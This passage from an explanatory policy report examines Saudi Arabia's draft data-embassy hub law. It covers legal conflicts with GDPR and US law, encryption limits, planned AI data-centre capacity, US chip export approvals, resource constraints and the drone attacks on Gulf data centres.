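If an American prosecutor demanded a patient's file, the provider might be unable to obey both American law and the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports the order or the transfer has some other legal basis. The draft would reduce conflicts between Saudi and French law, but it could not settle one between French and American law. An Extended Hub under American law could make matters worse for the hospital, because American law would then apply to the hosting service by design.

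Cloud companies already face this problem in Europe. According to MEXC, Google and Microsoft offer European customers local storage for sensitive data, with rules to limit access by the US government. Mayer-Schönberger said it "remains to be seen" whether these arrangements protect the data.

US sanctions could also affect a hub. The Baker Botts partners give the example of a data embassy whose home state is under a comprehensive US embargo. Even if the host country is not under sanctions, sending data or providing services to the site could cause serious compliance problems, especially if other companies did not realise whose data embassy it was.

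### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption lets a customer rely less on anyone's promises. If the hospital encrypts its files before sending them and keeps the keys in France, neither Saudi officials nor the American parent company can read the files. A demand for readable files would have to go to the hospital, which French courts supervise. The hospital loses most of this protection if the cloud company holds the keys.

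Holding the encryption keys abroad protects only the secrecy of the files. Someone could still delete the data, remove the servers or cut the power, and the only real defence against such a loss is a separate copy elsewhere. Encryption also tends to leave some activity visible, such as when a customer connects and how much data it sends.

Data in use are harder to protect than stored files. An AI system, for example, normally needs its model and the user's question in readable form while it computes an answer. In recommendations from 2021, the European Data Protection Board accepted strong encryption with keys held in Europe as an effective safeguard for stored backups. It could not envisage an effective technical measure for cloud services that need readable data if the destination's authorities had excessive powers of access. An encrypted archive would therefore be a much safer use of a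 hub than the AI work the law is named for.

Confidential computing narrows the gap by keeping data in a protected area of the chip during processing, so that the data centre's staff should not be able to read it. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* lists it among the baseline terms in the World Economic Forum's new framework, along with disclosure of logged access and the ability to move data out. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the system's design, and the host can switch the machine off.

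In a May 2026 paper, the Tony Blair Institute recommends that a guest state keep several technical functions for itself, including holding the encryption keys, deciding who may use the system, managing their access and auditing what they do. The state should also check less visible ways that others could control the system, such as through software updates, subcontractors and telecommunications links. A company that can install an update may be able to change or disable a system without entering the building.

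The institute also wants governments to sort their data by sensitivity before sending any abroad, and to keep the most sensitive work, such as intelligence, under stricter domestic control. Systems should be portable so that a government can restore them with another provider. Citizens should be able to find out what their government hosts abroad, who can see it, which law applies and what remedies they have.

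The guest and host should test all this together before a crisis, in exercises that include sanctions, economic coercion and armed conflict. The paper also warns that in a trade dispute, a host could use regulatory delays or compliance checks to make access slower or more expensive without openly breaking the agreement. The guest might not be able to tell whether a failure was technical or political. A tested copy in another country would let it keep operating while it investigated.

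## Would the law bring AI computing to the kingdom?

The law might attract some customers who would otherwise stay away, but companies are already planning large amounts of AI computing in Saudi Arabia without it. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute" and often measures it in megawatts (MW) of electrical power available to a site. Supporters expect foreign governments and firms to trust the kingdom with their data because their home countries' laws would apply to it. Supporters also expect this demand to justify building more data centres. Foreign control of some sites might also make the United States more willing to sell the advanced chips that AI needs.

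### What is running and what is planned

Saudi Arabia had 440.3 MW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, above a target of 400 MW, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report* (2025). The figure covers all data centres, including those that host bank records and government websites, so AI accounts for only part of it. The kingdom started from a small base. When Computer Weekly compared 20 markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in February 2025, only Athens had fewer data centres built or planned than Riyadh.

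Much of the planned growth comes from Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced up to 500 MW of capacity over five years. In November 2025 Humain added a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or similar equipment, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 600,000 would need about 1,200 MW. That is nearly three times the kingdom's capacity at the end of 2025, although some of the chips would go to sites in the United States.

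| Project | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Saudi data centres, end of 2025 | 440.3 MW | Running |
| Humain's first sites, Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Due in the second quarter of 2026; full opening unconfirmed |
| Humain's Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |
| Humain and DataVolt's campus, Oxagon | 1,500 MW | Work under way on the first 100 MW |
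| Humain's largest planned campus | 6,000 MW | Infrastructure contract awarded in September |

The plans for the first two sites come from Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports that Humain has since put into operation a system with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, which is serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. But the system could be far smaller than 100 MW, and there is no public confirmation that either site has reached its planned size.

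The larger projects are at a much earlier stage. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the cost of the Al-Saad contract at about $1 billion. Oxagon is an industrial zone in Neom, the kingdom's huge Red Sea development. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) dates the start of construction there to around September. The 6,000 MW campus described in MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) would have more than 13 times the capacity running in the kingdom at the end of 2025. The campus has an infrastructure contract but is still a long way from operating, since it would also need chips, power and customers.

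The large American cloud companies have separate plans. Google opened a cloud region (a group of data centres offered as one location) in Dammam in 2023, and Oracle runs regions in Jeddah and Riyadh. Microsoft (2026) promised to open one in the Eastern Province in November 2026. On 28 November its list of regions still described the site as "coming soon", according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a status page from the software company Ifynx. In August Amazon said that its Saudi region, a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion, was on track for December. There was no report of its opening by early December.

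### Do foreign customers need the law?

Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that the largest cloud companies "need this law to import data" into the kingdom and run language models there. These companies evidently don't need it to build in Saudi Arabia, but Sangha was talking about importing data, and most of the named customers of their Saudi cloud regions are local. Amazon lists a Saudi telecommunications group and a travel company among the organisations that will use its region. Microsoft emphasises keeping data inside the kingdom, whereas a hub is meant to bring in data from abroad.

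Humain's recent deals are better evidence because they involve foreign demand. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at the site, which would open in phases from the end of 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports another 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, and Amazon plans to offer up to 50 MW with Humain by 2028.

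These plans total about 150 MW. None is known to depend on the hub law, and no foreign state or company has publicly committed to a hub. The Nebius agreement is especially relevant because a European company signed it before having any promise that European law would apply. However, that agreement is preliminary, and the American customer's project still awaits a final contract.

The deals don't show how many customers stayed away because the law was not in place, since a health ministry that refused to consider Saudi Arabia would not announce it. The law would probably matter most to governments and regulated businesses, such as banks, whose data are sensitive and whose own rules make foreign hosting difficult. A company that trains an AI model on public web pages has less reason to worry about who can read the data.

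An AI company might still want protection for the model itself. The numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a few storage drives. The draft would presumably cover weights like other hosted data, limiting the Saudi authorities' power to demand a copy. This legal limit matters because encryption only partly protects a model while it is running.

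Sangha also noted that customers would want private fibre-optic lines to carry their data into and out of the kingdom "without monitoring", and that Saudi Arabia had not yet said how it would treat such lines. If a hub's servers had immunity but its cables did not, data could still be monitored in transit.

Meanwhile, the government is attracting investors by other means. The ministry's report describes faster permits, plots totalling more than 350,000 square metres and four technology zones for data-centre developers. In December 2025 the cabinet approved rules for the cloud-computing special economic zone that the kingdom had launched in 2023. Such zones typically offer investors tax breaks and simpler rules rather than a foreign legal system. The cabinet could evidently act on cloud computing when it wanted to, so the hub law may not have been a priority.

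### How Saudi Arabia got access to American chips

In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The rule exempted a small group of close allies, but not Saudi Arabia. President Donald Trump's administration scrapped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that the rule was meant to hinder only a few countries but had held back partners such as Saudi Arabia.

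The same week, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with 18,000 of its Grace Blackwell chips as the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand. Humain still had to wait for a US licence, which exporters had needed since October 2023 to send such chips to Saudi Arabia. The repeal left that requirement in place, so Computer Weekly was wrong to describe the repeal as the end of US export controls on the most advanced chips.

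Humain therefore tried to reassure American officials directly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given them detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei. "I will never do that," he said in an interview, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

On 19 November the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It is unclear from the Middle East Institute's account whether each company could buy that many or whether they had to share the total. Based on the institute's estimate of chips per gigawatt, even the full 35,000 would use only about 70 MW, or 14% of the 500 MW that Humain and Nvidia had planned.

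The authorisation depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The institute urged the department to publish them and to set a timetable for delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives. The published standards would cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and measures to stop technology from reaching restricted countries.

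Humain's newest plan, from October 2026, would add about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 MW. EconoTimes notes that Humain has not said whether these additions count towards its earlier targets. If the chips come on top of the original 18,000, the total would be 45,000, which is more than the November authorisation allowed even if the whole allowance went to Humain. Humain would then need further American approval, unless it has already received it.

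All these deals went ahead without the hub law. Nvidia announced its sale while CST was still collecting comments on the draft. American approval followed six months later, with no known progress on the law in between, and its known conditions applied to the companies rather than to Saudi legislation. The draft may still have helped by showing that the kingdom was willing to accept foreign oversight.

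### Could a hub give the United States more control?

A more ambitious argument for the law is that data embassies could let the United States control computing power inside the kingdom, as Bloomberg suggested, according to a May 2025 EnterpriseAM report. The aim would be to stop China from acquiring advanced military AI through Saudi companies such as Humain.

If an American cloud company ran an Extended Hub under American law, an American court could order it to keep records of its customers, and the agreement between the two governments could allow American inspectors to count the chips. Saudi authorities would have given up most of their power to obstruct either. Officials would then have better ways to check whether chips had disappeared from the site or a Chinese company was secretly renting them.

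However, the United States has most of this control without the draft law. It can make inspections and customer checks a condition of an export licence, and an American company must obey American law wherever it operates. A hub would mainly add a Saudi promise not to interfere. The argument is weakest for Humain's own data centres. For one to become an Extended Hub under American law, the US government would have to guarantee Humain's compliance, which it has little obvious reason to do.

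Saudi Arabia also could not satisfy American export rules by passing a law, because the rules depend largely on where the chips go, who receives them and what they are for. A chip in a Riyadh hub is still in Saudi Arabia, whichever country's law governs the data on it. Even an American company that sends chips to its own Saudi data centre may need a licence. American officials could take the hub law into account when deciding whether to grant one, but they could also ignore it, demand more or change the rules later.

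The law might even make some licences harder to get. If Saudi Arabia approved China as a Designated Foreign State, a Chinese company could become a Virtual Hub customer, and Saudi law would treat its content as under the exclusive jurisdiction of Chinese authorities. The published summaries of the draft give no criteria that would prevent this. The United States would be unlikely to want its best chips in such a hub, so it would probably insist on a say in who the customers are and perhaps in which states are approved.

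### Power, water and the local market

Investors have other reasons to build in the kingdom, including its land, its location and its wealthy state fund. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) describes a similar offer. Stephen Beard of Knight Frank told Computer Weekly that the kingdom could be one of the world's seven largest data-centre markets within a decade. Knight Frank put recent commitments by American cloud companies at $9 billion by 2027, and was handling $7 billion of deals.

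Computer Weekly reported that electricity costs about 20% less in Saudi Arabia than in the United Kingdom. For AI, this saving is small compared with the price of the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The Middle East Institute's ratio implies about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the site's other equipment, or about 17,500 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. At an assumed British price of 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $3,500, so the saving would be $700 a year per chip. A developer who could connect a large site a year earlier in Saudi Arabia than in Europe would probably gain much more from the earlier start than from the cheaper electricity.

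Solar power is cheapest during the day, but AI data centres normally run through the night. They would need batteries or gas-fired power, both of which raise the cost. Summer heat also makes cooling harder.

Cooling water could also limit AI computing in the kingdom. Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers and relies heavily on desalinated seawater. Data centres that cool by evaporation use about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, on a commonly cited average, so a 100 MW site running continuously would need about 4.3 million litres a day. Desalinating that much water in a modern plant would take less than 1% of the electricity the site used, so the cost alone would not stop a project. It would be harder to secure a reliable supply in a dry city such as Riyadh, hundreds of kilometres from the sea. Developers can recirculate the water or cool with air instead, but air cooling uses more electricity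 in hot weather.

Beard's main doubt was about demand. He expected computing companies to invest in Saudi Arabia to serve Saudi Arabia, and thought the idea of a global "super-hub" was flawed. Distance supports his view for services that need quick responses, because a user in Paris will usually get a faster answer from a data centre in Frankfurt than from one in Riyadh. Long cable routes can also fail, as in September 2025, when damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic. Training an AI model is less sensitive to such delays, because most of the communication happens between chips in the same building.

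The evidence since then is mixed. The cloud regions largely fit Beard's prediction, but Nebius and the unnamed American customer suggest some demand from abroad. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Humain's data centres could eventually reach several gigawatts. Foreign customers' plans, at roughly 150 MW, would use only a small part of that, so Humain would need many more customers or very strong growth at home.

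### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from fighting the fires. It advised customers in the region to back up their data and consider moving their systems elsewhere.

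Cloud companies normally protect customers against a fire or power failure by spreading each region over several separate sites. This works less well in a war, when an enemy can attack more than one site on the same day. Bahrain had passed the Gulf's first data embassy law more than seven years earlier, but legal immunity gives no physical protection against drones and would not necessarily make attackers more cautious. The Saudi draft allows a hub to be one section of a larger building, so a foreign government's records could be destroyed in an attack on another occupant's servers.

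Saudi Arabia faces similar dangers. In 2019 drones and missiles struck its oil facilities at Abqaiq and temporarily cut the kingdom's oil output by about half. Abqaiq is in the Eastern Province, which faces Iran across the Gulf. Google's cloud region, Microsoft's planned one and Humain's Dammam site are in the same province. Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, is much farther from Iran, but distance is only a partial defence against long-range weapons.

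The Middle East Institute has argued that the Gulf's AI plans can survive the war, and later investment supports this. Amazon reaffirmed its Saudi opening date almost six months after the attacks, and in September Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar expansion in the Gulf states (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East*). Evidence from two other think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Royal United Services Institute, is less encouraging. A data centre is a large, fixed target, and protecting it with air defences could cost far more than an attacker spends on drones. Insurers and lenders may also charge more for the risk, which would quickly use up any saving on electricity.

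Yet war also makes it more valuable to keep a copy of important data abroad. In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so it could move government data to foreign cloud services. Those copies helped the state keep working when Russian missiles threatened its data centres. The attacks in the Gulf give other governments a strong reason to do the same.

That demand would not necessarily benefit Saudi Arabia. Bahrain and the UAE would gain little from a backup in Saudi Arabia that the same war could destroy, and would do better with a site in Europe or Asia. Saudi Arabia might want its own data embassy abroad. A Saudi hub would make more sense for a distant government that faced different threats, as long as it kept another copy elsewhere.
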